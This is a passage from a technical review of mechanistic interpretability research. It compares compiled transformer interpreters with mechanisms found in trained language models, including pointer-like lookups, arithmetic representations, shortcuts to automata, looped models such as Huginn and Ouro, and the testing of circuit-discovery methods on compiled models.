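The network also stores variable names and values separately, as a hand-built memory does. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions in the residual stream that carry the number and 26 that carry the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%.

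Wu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read the values of all variables from the vector at the end of each line. These recovered the complete state in less than 9% of cases. Wu and colleagues infer that the network tracks only what it needs to answer the query. This seems unlikely, because each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the vectors in the assignment lines can't depend on which variable the last line asks for. The network has to treat distractor chains the same way as the queried chain. It probably stores each value at the line that assigned it, in which case no single vector would contain the complete state.

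The shortcut from the middle phase never disappeared. When the answer is on line 1, the early layers usually move the number straight to the last position instead of passing it along the chain. This shortcut depends on the length of the program. Accuracy on these programs drops sharply below 14 lines and above 17, but when the answer is further down, accuracy stays high from 2 to 25 lines. The overall accuracy of 99.9% therefore comes from two mechanisms, only one of which is general.

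Parts of the general mechanism remain unclear. In chains of four assignments, patching can trace the number only as far as the second assignment. The network stays accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments when the answer is not on the first two lines, although its training chains had at most four. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic method. But the first three copies already take up layers 6 to 9, so at that rate a 12-layer network could not make a dozen copies. If the test programs had the usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three other lines, and a shortcut might do well with so few wrong numbers to choose from.

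*Assign and Add* (2026) examines a toy transformer that looks up variables and adds their values in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. According to its analysis of weights and attention patterns, an induction head finds the value of each variable and the MLP adds the values. The SUBLEQ machine also uses attention for fetching and MLPs for arithmetic.

### Pointers in language models

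The best evidence for pointer-like lookup in large language models comes from stories instead of code. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave models short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model had to output what one character believes a container holds.

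Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism they found a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits in the residual stream next to the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model needs the payload. An attention head then matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the payload. This is the same kind of lookup as in the constructed memory, with the pointer as the query, the address as the key and the payload as the value.

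Answering a question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks in a row. The addresses are "ordering IDs", which record whether a character, object or drink came first or second in the story. The first lookback uses the IDs of Carla and the cup to find the ID of the drink, which is "second". The next one uses "second" as a pointer and retrieves the word "coffee". In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the steps are:

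| Layers | Position | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Character and object | Their own ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drink | The IDs of its character and object, and its own ID |
| 34–52 | Last position of the prompt | The ID of the correct drink |
| After 56 | Last position of the prompt | The word for the drink |

Prakash and colleagues patched the vector at the last position from one story into another. Suppose the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the other. Patching the vector from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the vector contains the word itself. Patching it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. Neither story would produce this answer on its own, since beer is the wrong drink in the coffee story and doesn't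 occur in the tea story. The vector must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story.

This is close to following a pointer in a computer, but the memory has only two entries. The experiments used 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, and they don't show how well the method would work with hundreds of variables. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also finds that language models use more than one kind of address. They can find an item by its place in the order, by the word associated with it in the text, or by a direct pointer to it. A designer would normally use one kind throughout. On questions in this study such as "Which box contains the medicine?", preventing the last position from attending to "medicine" in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%.

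In these stories each container gets only one drink, whereas programs constantly overwrite variables. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) proposes a group of attention heads that handle such updates in language models. Its experiments compare this group with random groups of the same size. They also change the internal label that links an item to its container and measure whether attention shifts to the other container.

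Attention patterns can be misleading if they aren't checked with interventions. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested models on prompts that link names to cities. In Pythia 1B, the five heads whose attention seemed most relevant to the task hurt performance. They attended mainly to the start of the text, and only slightly more to the correct city than to a wrong one. Excluding heads that attend mostly to the start isn't a reliable fix, because in OLMo, heads of this type formed the circuit that did the task. A head's role in one model is therefore an unreliable guide to its role in another.

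### Addition on several dials

The SUBLEQ machine and Loom store numbers in binary and calculate each bit of the result with threshold tests. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a very different representation in three language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number a by its position on several dials, together with a component that grows with a. Mathematically, the representation is a linear combination of a and the pairs

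cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A dial with period T returns to its starting point after T steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a generalised helix, and propose that the models add two numbers by adding their angles on each dial. For 27 + 35, the positions are:

| Period | 27 | 35 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 27 | 35 | 62 |

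On the dial with period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 62 into 61 or 63. On the dial with period 10, they are 36 degrees apart, so the last digit is easier to read. The linear component can distinguish 62 from 162.

To test whether the models use this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated a number's vector with the closest helix, which has only nine components. They ran the model on a different number, substituted the first number's vector or an approximation of it, and measured how much the score of the first number's correct answer rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by 8.34 with the original vector and by 7.21 with the helix. It rose by 6.13 with an approximation built from the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, and by 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial.

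In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. This is again a division between fetching by attention and calculating by MLPs. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices. They suspect identities such as

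cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

so the step that performs the addition is still a hypothesis.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) offers a rival account, in which language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, and their combined effect favours the right answer. For example, one neuron in layer 30 raises the scores of tokens such as "5", "05" and "005". The paper classifies it under two heuristics, one for results that match 005 and one for results from 4 to 6.

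The two accounts can describe the same neuron. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a heuristic and also reads the dial with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to about 4,600 important neurons as waves with the helix's periods. Replacing the real inputs with these waves preserved about 75% of the performance, so the dials explain much of it but not all. They suggest that the method may be one of several, particularly in Llama, where the helix for the sum has less influence on the answer.

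Neither account resembles binary subtraction. The constructed circuits give exact results for every pair of numbers that fits in their registers. The language models were given only numbers from 0 to 99, each a single token, and their accuracy ranged from 77% for Pythia to 98% for Llama. Models that split numbers into digits must need another mechanism to combine the digits.

### Shortcuts for long sequences of steps

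A program also changes its state step by step, and each step depends on the result of the last. In an early study, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how a transformer with a few layers could follow a hundred such steps. They studied finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and recognise regular languages. They call a network a shortcut if it gives the same results as the automaton with far fewer layers than steps.

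Liu and colleagues proved that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. It combines neighbouring steps in pairs, like the looped transformers for regular languages that Merrill and Sabharwal later constructed. Many automata also have a shortcut whose depth does not depend on the number of steps. Krohn and Rhodes proved that these automata can be broken down into simple counters and resettable memories, and a single layer can simulate each part. The other automata contain something as complicated as the rearrangements of five objects.

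Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with up to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata on sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy, although training was often unstable. The learned shortcuts were fragile. On parity, accuracy fell when a sequence contained an unusual number of ones, which suggests that the networks counted the ones, as some networks later trained by Shaw and colleagues did. Networks that wrote out the intermediate states and whose attention favoured recent tokens learned the step-by-step method instead, and kept perfect accuracy on longer sequences.

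These results show that training finds shortcuts, but they don't identify which ones. Liu and colleagues looked at attention patterns in networks trained on an automaton that moves left and right between two walls. Some heads attended to the most recent contact with a wall, as in their construction. The researchers did not test these heads with interventions, and did not claim that the networks had learned the constructed algorithms.

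### Rearrangements in a tree

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used interventions to work out how a trained network tracks the order of three or five objects. The network reads a list of rearrangements and has to give the order after each one.

Consider three objects in the order ABC and four rearrangements. The code 231 means that the new order consists of the object now in second place, then the third, then the first. There are two ways to find the final order:

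| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement | 213 | 231 | 213 | 132 |
| One step at a time | BAC | ACB | CAB | CBA |
| Tree, first round | | Moves 1–2: 132 | | Moves 3–4: 231 |
| Tree, second round | | | | Moves 1–4: 321 |

The step-by-step method updates the order four times, and each update depends on the result of the one before it. The tree combines the moves themselves. Doing 213 and then 231 is equivalent to the single rearrangement 132, and the last two moves together are equivalent to 231. These two calculations can happen at the same time. Combining their results gives 321, which turns ABC into CBA. The tree finds this final order without computing the order after move 3, which was CAB.

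For 100 moves, the step-by-step method needs 100 updates in sequence, while the tree needs seven rounds. In the transformer version, each position first combines its own move with the previous one, then covers the last four moves, then the last eight, and so on. By the end, the order after every move is available.

Li and colleagues trained language models, mainly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 moves. To distinguish the methods, they changed the first move in a sequence, which usually changes the answer, and then restored the original activations for the first few positions at a chosen layer. If this brought back the original answer, those positions still held information about the first move that later layers needed. This information would travel one position per layer in a step-by-step method, while in a tree the distance it travels would double with each layer. The trained models showed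 the doubling pattern. They had too few layers to process 100 moves one per layer, so it is not surprising that they didn't use the step-by-step method on long sequences.

Some models combined the tree with a shortcut based on whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. In the example, 213 and 132 each take one swap and 231 takes two, so the four moves take five swaps in total. Because five is odd, the final order must be BAC, ACB or CBA, the only three of the six possible orders that are an odd number of swaps away from ABC. These models work out odd or even in their early layers, with heads that attend almost exclusively to moves that take an odd number of swaps. They use a tree for the remaining information. Interventions in the middle layers separated the two parts, since they could make the answer wrong specifically about odd or even.

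Which method a model learned depended partly on chance. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples sometimes produced different methods. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to use the plain tree, while those trained from scratch tended to add the shortcut. GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Training a model first on the odd-or-even question made it more likely to learn the shortcut. The plain tree generally worked on somewhat longer sequences, but accuracy with either method fell steeply beyond a certain length, usually close to the training length.

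The tree is closer to a previously published theoretical construction than any other trained mechanism in this comparison. Li and colleagues caution that a model could pass their tests and still differ from the idealised algorithm in its details. The experiments also don't show whether language models use a tree when they read ordinary text or code.

### Conditions and branches

The SUBLEQ machine branches by computing a flag, then using it to choose between any two addresses. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for these two stages in language models that follow a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat".

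The condition and the answer normally go together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a vector contains. Thavarasa and Sukumar separated them by also giving the models a rule with the two animals swapped:

| Rule | Number | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 | True | Dog |
| Normal | 2 | False | Cat |
| Swapped | 7 | True | Cat |
| Swapped | 2 | False | Dog |

Suppose Thavarasa and Sukumar patch a vector from the last of these prompts into the first. If the vector contains the condition "false", the model should answer "cat", because it still follows the normal rule. If the vector contains the answer, the model should still answer "dog". In Gemma-3-4B, the output followed the patched condition in at least 97% of cases when the patch was in layers 20 to 22. From layer 23 onwards, it followed the patched answer. Across three models and six languages, 17 of 18 combinations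 met a strict criterion that they had set in advance, and the other narrowly missed it. The models therefore compute something like the machine's flag.

The second stage looks less like the constructed one. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a method to find directions in the residual stream that switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". In all three models, it found directions that did this almost perfectly but had almost no effect on a different pair of words. Training on two pairs at once also failed to produce directions that worked for a third, unrelated pair. Testing only the first pair would have made the directions look like a general switch.

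Such a switch might still exist, since the searches covered only small groups of heads and at most eight directions at one layer. The task is also much simpler than branching in a program, because the model chooses one word and then stops, whereas a jump determines which instructions the machine executes next.

### Models trained on code

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model trained specifically for code, pairs of short Python programs that compute the same digit. One program might add 2 to a variable in a loop that runs three times, while the other has the addition written out three times.

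At each layer, Chen and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could read the correct answer from the vector at the end of the prompt. They also patched that vector into a prompt that contained the question but no program, to test whether the model's remaining layers could use it to answer. The classifier usually succeeded at a much earlier layer. The average gap was 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth.

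The model reached the first point at about the same layer for loops and repeated lines, but differed in how it got from there to a usable answer. For programs with two variables, Chen and colleagues traced the difference to late-layer MLPs. Their test could underestimate what the model can do, because the later layers may normally need the program, which is missing from the second prompt. The experiments show when an answer becomes usable, but not the steps that produce it, and they don't identify a program counter, a memory address or a jump.

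Models trained on execution traces would be a better place to look for a learned interpreter. The largest open one is Code World Model, which Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, released with 32 billion parameters. Its training included Python traces from more than 120 million functions, according to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026). Each step of a trace contains the line that Python executes and the state of the variables. As *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains, two dots stand for a variable that has not changed. If a function receives x = 3 and computes y = x + 1, the trace looks roughly like this:

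| Line | State |
|---|---|
| def f(x) | x: 3 |
| y = x + 1 | x: .., y: 4 |
| return y | x: .., y: .. |

To find the current value of x, the model has to look back past the dots to the last entry that contains a number. CWM may look up the latest write, as Percepta's interpreter does, recompute the value from the code, or pass it along from one row of dots to the next. Patching an earlier value could help distinguish these possibilities, and CWM's weights are public. But there does not yet seem to be a published circuit for CWM or for the MicroPy interpreter that Xu and colleagues trained.

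### Constructed and trained parts compared

Each intervention described here isolates a single operation, and the studies use different models and tasks, so the trained counterparts in the table do not together form one complete interpreter.

| Constructed part | Trained counterpart | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing: a query matches the key of one memory cell | Lookbacks that match ordering IDs | Strong for short stories with two characters; untested on code |
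| Copying a value between positions | Heads that pass a number along a chain of assignments | Strong for up to three assignments in a toy model; unclear for longer chains |
| Overwriting a memory cell | A proposed group of heads for updated bindings | Preliminary; natural-language tasks |
| Binary subtraction with threshold tests | Addition on dials, perhaps as one of several heuristics | Good for how models represent numbers up to 99; the adding step itself is unknown |
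| Updating the state once per pass | A tree of combined steps, sometimes with an odd-or-even shortcut | Good for rearrangements; unknown for programs |
| Branch flag | The truth of a condition, in the middle layers | Strong for simple rules in natural language |
| Choosing between any two addresses | No general switch found | Limited, because the search covered only a few kinds of mechanism |
| Program counter | None identified | No direct test; most of the tasks don't require one |
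| Rounding away errors | None identified | No direct test |

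## What the loops do in trained looped language models

In the SUBLEQ machine, each pass through the layers executes one instruction because its designers chose the weights to do that. Since 2025, researchers have trained looped transformers with billions of parameters on ordinary text. These models are trained only to predict the next token, so no one specifies in advance what each loop does.

### Huginn and Ouro

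In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. The first two layers encode the text, the next four form the loop, and the last two turn the final state into a prediction. When the loop runs 32 times, a token passes through 2 + 4·32 + 2 = 132 layers. The loop starts from a random state, and every pass also receives the output of the first two layers. During training, the number of passes varied randomly around an average of 32.

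Huginn has no trained stopping mechanism. A user can fix the number of loops or stop when the predicted next-token probabilities barely change from one loop to the next.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, which loops its entire stack of layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48. Training with eight loops was unstable, so Zhu and colleagues reduced the number to four. Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, and training improves all of these predictions. After each loop, a small gate gives the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. If the first three probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the chance of having stopped rises from 0.1 to 0.37 and then 0.685. With a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after the third loop.

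The table shows accuracy in percent for different numbers of loops. SciQ tests science facts, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MMLU has exam questions from many subjects.

| Model and test | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, SciQ | 47.1 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| Huginn, GSM8K with written steps | 0.0 | – | – | 34.8 |
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 67.5 | 64.5 | – |
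| Ouro 2.6B tuned for reasoning, olympiad problems | 19.0 | 76.4 | 39.3 | – |

Ouro gets worse beyond the four loops it was trained with, especially on hard problems. Ouro and Huginn score low with one loop, but these scores exaggerate the benefit of looping because both models learned to rely on several loops. Geiping and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a non-looped version of Huginn on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored 9.0% on GSM8K, compared with 1.8% for the non-looped version, and 80.6% on SciQ, compared with 73.2%. However, Huginn also used much more computation.

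Loops seem to help models combine facts more than store them. When Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, looped and ordinary models both memorised about two bits per parameter. On nested arithmetic with 24 operations, two layers looped six times reached 78% accuracy. The same two layers without a loop reached 7.5%, and 12 separate layers reached 34.8%.

### Rival readings of a loop

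Each loop might carry out a step of an algorithm, like an instruction in the hand-built machine. It might instead refine an estimate. *Solve the Loop* (2026) favours this view and describes looped blocks as an approximate search for a fixed point (a state that another loop would leave unchanged) that stops after a set number of steps. Or looping might just make the network deeper without adding parameters, with each loop doing what separate layers would have done at that depth.

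| Reading | Progress in each loop | Result of stopping early | Effect of extra loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of an algorithm | A definite operation, such as one lookup | An intermediate result | None, if the program has halted |
| Refinement | Large at first, then smaller | A rough version of the final answer | Almost none |
| Added depth | Different work at different depths | An unfinished state | Unpredictable beyond the trained depth |

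These readings overlap. Newton's method for inverting a matrix is an algorithm, and each of its steps refines an estimate. Reaching a fixed point doesn't rule out an algorithm either, because the SUBLEQ machine reaches one when its last instruction jumps to itself. Examining what the state contains before it settles, and what happens when someone changes it, is more informative.

### Simulating written reasoning

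Language models often do better if they write out intermediate steps before answering, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove that loops can replace this writing. Suppose an ordinary transformer with a fixed input length writes m tokens of reasoning. A looped transformer with slightly more layers can produce the same result in m loops, if m blank tokens follow the input. In each loop:

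1. The original transformer's layers run at every position.
2. An MLP converts the output into a token, and then into the vector that represents this token as input.
3. An attention head moves that vector one position to the right, into the next blank.
4. A loop counter tells each position whether to accept the new vector or keep its old contents.

Each loop therefore fills in one more token of the reasoning. The simulation is wasteful because each loop also repeats the computation at every other position and discards the results. Like the other constructions, it is an existence proof.

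The experiments in the same paper don't test whether training finds this construction. A single layer looped 12 times learned to add 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6% accuracy, almost as well as 12 separate layers. Another single layer, looped six times, solved 32 chained inductions with 99.5% accuracy. Six loops are too few to follow 32 links one at a time, so this network must combine links, perhaps in a tree.

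Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models on ordinary text:

| Accuracy in percent | 4 layers | 4 layers looped 6 times | 24 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Maths word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Simple reasoning tasks | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

In the simple reasoning tasks, the model has to give the value of a variable after a few assignments, such as d after "a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b". The looped model beats the 24-layer one on these tasks with only a sixth as many layers of weights.

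Another experiment makes the evidence for a learned algorithm less clear. Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that made the weights of successive four-layer blocks similar. Its score on maths word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, and its score on the simple reasoning tasks from 47.5% to 57.2%, with almost no change in how well it predicted text. Similar weights may therefore be enough to provide much of the benefit of looping. This fits the added-depth reading, with the shared weights helpfully constraining training.

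### Looking for intermediate answers

If Huginn works through a problem one step per loop, intermediate results might be visible before the final answer. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, using small arithmetic problems such as 2·3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They told the model to answer immediately and ran 16 loops. After each layer, they converted the state into a ranking of possible next tokens in two ways. The logit lens rescales the state and applies only the model's output matrix. What they call the coda lens first runs Huginn's last two layers.

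On 67 questions that the model answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in rank during the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. Around the sixth loop, the two swapped places in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but they did not test this.

The logit lens and the coda lens often disagreed about the same state. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens gave tokens such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. An intermediate result could also be present in a form that neither lens can read. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against hidden steps.

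In theory, a looped transformer can use its loops in place of written reasoning, but Huginn mostly doesn't. Without written steps, its score on GSM8K rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and 256 loops brought no further gain. With written steps, it scored at least 24.9%.

### Fixed points and repeated attention

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer's output was from its value after 128 loops in Huginn, Ouro, Parcae, and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to loop its middle layers. In all of them except Ouro, the outputs settled quickly. Each layer settled at its own value, so the state then moved through the same cycle in every loop.

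Feeding the input back in at each loop helps explain this. In a simplified linear model, each loop multiplies the old state by a factor and adds the input. The difference between two starting states shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size after five loops if the factor is 0.25, but never shrinks if the factor is 1. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with different factors and at most 16 loops. When the models ran for many more loops, predictions stayed stable with a factor of 0.25 but got worse with a factor of 1.

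Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn also follows similar paths from different random starting states. This favours refinement, since the SUBLEQ machine would run a different computation if its memory started with random contents. But on some tokens, particularly in arithmetic, Huginn's state circles around a point, and on others it drifts steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the drift could count loops, but they didn't test this by intervening on it. Blayney and colleagues report that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point.

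*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that later tokens in Huginn can settle before earlier ones. This differs from the simulation of written reasoning, where positions become final from left to right. Loop counts also don't track the apparent amount of calculation. With the automatic stopping rule, Huginn used on average 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths, though many tokens in a maths answer may be easy to predict.

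A looped model's answer can stop changing from loop to loop and still be wrong. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) cites work on Huginn and Ouro that distinguishes whether a loop's answer matches the final answer from whether it is correct. Zhu and colleagues interpret changing answers in Ouro as a sign of real reasoning. When Ouro judged whether 1,000 pairs of questions had the same meaning, answering "yes" or "no" for each pair, its answers after loops 2 and 4 agreed only 36% of the time. Random guesses would agree about half the time, so the low figure suggests that one loop leaned towards "yes" and the other towards "no", which could happen without reasoning about individual pairs.

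Attention patterns allow a more direct comparison with the hand-built machine, whose instruction-fetching head follows the program counter. Blayney and colleagues found that each layer's attention is very similar across loops, even in Ouro's first eight loops. These models therefore don't seem to step through their input as an interpreter steps through a program. However, the measurements average over all heads, so they could miss a few heads whose attention does move between loops.

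Each loop also tends to repeat the stages of a complete ordinary model. Within a loop, the amount of information that attention mixes between tokens varies with depth, and the state becomes easier to read as a next-token prediction towards the end. In Ouro, the first layers of each later loop partly reverse this change, turning the prediction back into a form that the middle layers can use. Under the simplest version of the added-depth reading, the stages would occur only once, spread over all 96 layers of the smaller Ouro's four loops. Ouro's training partly forces the repetition by requiring a prediction after every loop. The converted Llama makes its prediction in separate final layers, and its loop repeats only the middle stages.

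### Changing the state between loops

A program can store a value in one pass and use it in a later one. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, looked for similar behavior in Ouro and Huginn. One of their prompts asks about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", so the model has to represent Italy without reading the word. They followed the concept using a linear map that estimates how small changes at one layer affect a later layer on average.

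In Ouro, the map carried "Italy" from the middle of a loop to its end, but not from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3, although both states represented Italy. Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro converts the content into something close to output tokens at the end of each loop and encodes it again in the next. To change a concept, they had to repeat the edit in every remaining loop, because later loops tended to rebuild the original. In Huginn, an edit had an effect for only about two loops, but content lasted longer because the model kept recomputing it from the input.

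In the SUBLEQ machine, editing a single memory cell would be enough. Neither trained model appears to store concepts this way. Huginn recomputes them from the input, as one would expect from refinement.

The most algorithm-like behaviour appears in a task that requires two lookups. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, gave Ouro short lists of facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", and asked for the colour in Bob's box. Ouro 2.6B chose the right colour out of four 65% of the time after loop 1 and 99.5% of the time after loop 3. It could already do either lookup alone almost perfectly after loop 1, so the later loops mainly helped it combine them.

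Mu and Wang then copied the attention queries at the last position from loop 3 into loop 1, at the same layers and heads. This corrected 97% of the questions that the model had got wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3. Queries from a different question corrected 21%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Copying the keys and values of the two relevant facts instead corrected only 33%. The later loops therefore seem to improve the model's queries more than how it stores the facts, although freezing the stored values also reduced the normal gain from looping.

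To find out what the queries contain, Mu and Wang moved them from one list to another in which Bob has a different box. If the queries carried the answer, the model would name the colour from the first list, but it did so in only 8% of cases. In 48%, it named the colour that the second list gives for the first list's box, which suggests that the queries specify which box to look up. In another 35%, it named the colour in the same position in the second list as the answer in the first, so the queries may combine more than one kind of address.

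This resembles following a pointer, but it doesn't show that one loop performs one lookup. Loop 1 alone solves most of the two-step questions, and the experiment doesn't show where Ouro works out the box. On natural questions, the transplanted queries helped the larger Ouro less and didn't help the smaller one.

Tests on longer chains would better distinguish these explanations of what the loops do. If each loop adds a fixed number of links, the longest chain a model can follow should grow in proportion to the number of loops. If loops combine links in pairs, it should double with each loop. If loops refine an answer, accuracy might instead improve gradually on chains of every length. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) tracked progress in small looped transformers trained to follow eight links in six or eight loops. Every loop used the same weights, but progress varied from loop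 to loop, so the networks did not repeat one fixed step. The answer eventually stopped changing when the loops continued.

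## Compiled models as tests of interpretability tools

The two lenses that Lu and colleagues used on Huginn often gave different readings of the same state, and nobody could check which was right because nobody knows exactly what Huginn computes. With a compiled model, researchers can check a method's explanation against the program they compiled. Lindner and colleagues liken interpretability research without such models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

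Most of these tests evaluate circuit discovery methods, which search automatically for a network's circuits. These methods treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each component to every later one, since they all share the residual stream. The compiler's record shows which edges the program uses. Each method scores every edge, and a good method scores the edges the program uses higher than the rest.

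The usual measure is the edge AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. Suppose a network has five edges, and the two that belong to the circuit come first and third in a method's ranking. There are six ways to pair a circuit edge with an edge outside the circuit, and the circuit edge ranks higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

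### Early tests with Tracr

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that tries removing a network's edges one at a time. If the output barely changes, ACDC leaves the edge out before testing the next one. Conmy and colleagues mostly checked the results against circuits that people had found by hand in trained models. For a GPT-2 Small circuit that compares numbers, they report that ACDC selected 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found manually. But circuits found by hand can be wrong, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests.

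Conmy and colleagues got firmer answers from two Tracr models. One uses a circuit of 10 edges to compute the fraction of tokens that are x, and the other uses a circuit of 15 edges to reverse a list. Removing an edge means replacing the value it carries with something else. When the researchers used zero as the replacement, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly.

Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of notes on the paper, however, describes ACDC's results as quite poor on list reversal and underwhelming on the fraction task. Across all tasks, including those with circuits found by hand, ACDC had an AUROC of 0.596, compared with 0.692 for Subnetwork Probing, a method that trains a mask over the network's components.

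The replacement values probably explain the difference. Zero suits Tracr models because their unused parts output zero anyway. The alternative is to take the value from a run on a second input, which for list reversal was a random rearrangement of the same list. The reversal program computes the length of the list, which is the same after rearrangement, so replacing that value changes nothing and the edges that carry it look unimportant. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, points out that the choice of replacement can even reverse the ranking of methods.

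Conmy and colleagues also ran the methods on networks with scrambled query, key and value matrices, which should not be able to do the task. According to Bau Lab, Subnetwork Probing still found circuits that appeared to do it, while ACDC did not. Subnetwork Probing, which had the higher average score, was therefore also more likely to find circuits that weren't there.

### Why compiled models may be too easy

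*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) objects that Tracr's models differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions. Trained networks often store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Compiled models also lack layer normalisation. A method that kept every component with non-zero weights would probably do well on many Tracr models, but it would keep everything in a trained network.

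Goworek and colleagues illustrate the gap with two Breakout networks of the same shape, neither of them a transformer. GPT-6 Astra wrote one, which is sparse and has non-zero weights with a typical size of 10. The other was trained by reinforcement learning and uses nearly all its weights, with a typical size of 0.08.

Passing a test on a compiled model therefore shows only that a method can find a mechanism when nothing obscures it. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar. A failure seems more informative, since a method that misses an unobscured mechanism will probably not find one among thousands of overlapping features, but the test itself may be flawed, as with the rearranged lists. Lindner and colleagues also point out that some methods might depend on properties that only trained networks have.

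### Compressing Tracr's residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix W that translates between the original dimensions and the smaller set. Every layer writes through W and reads through its transpose, while all the compiled weights stay frozen. The training loss is

loss = error in the final output + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²,

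where hᵢ is the output of layer i in the compiled model and ĥᵢ is the same layer's output in the compressed one. The second term pushes the compressed model to follow the original program at every layer.

The model for the fraction of x's shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Because Lindner and colleagues knew what each of the 14 dimensions meant, they could see what happened to it. With 8 dimensions, the result was:

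| Original contents | After compression |
|---|---|
| Token x, is_x and frac_prevs | Mostly kept separate |
| Tokens a, b and c | Dropped |
| Position numbers | In superposition |

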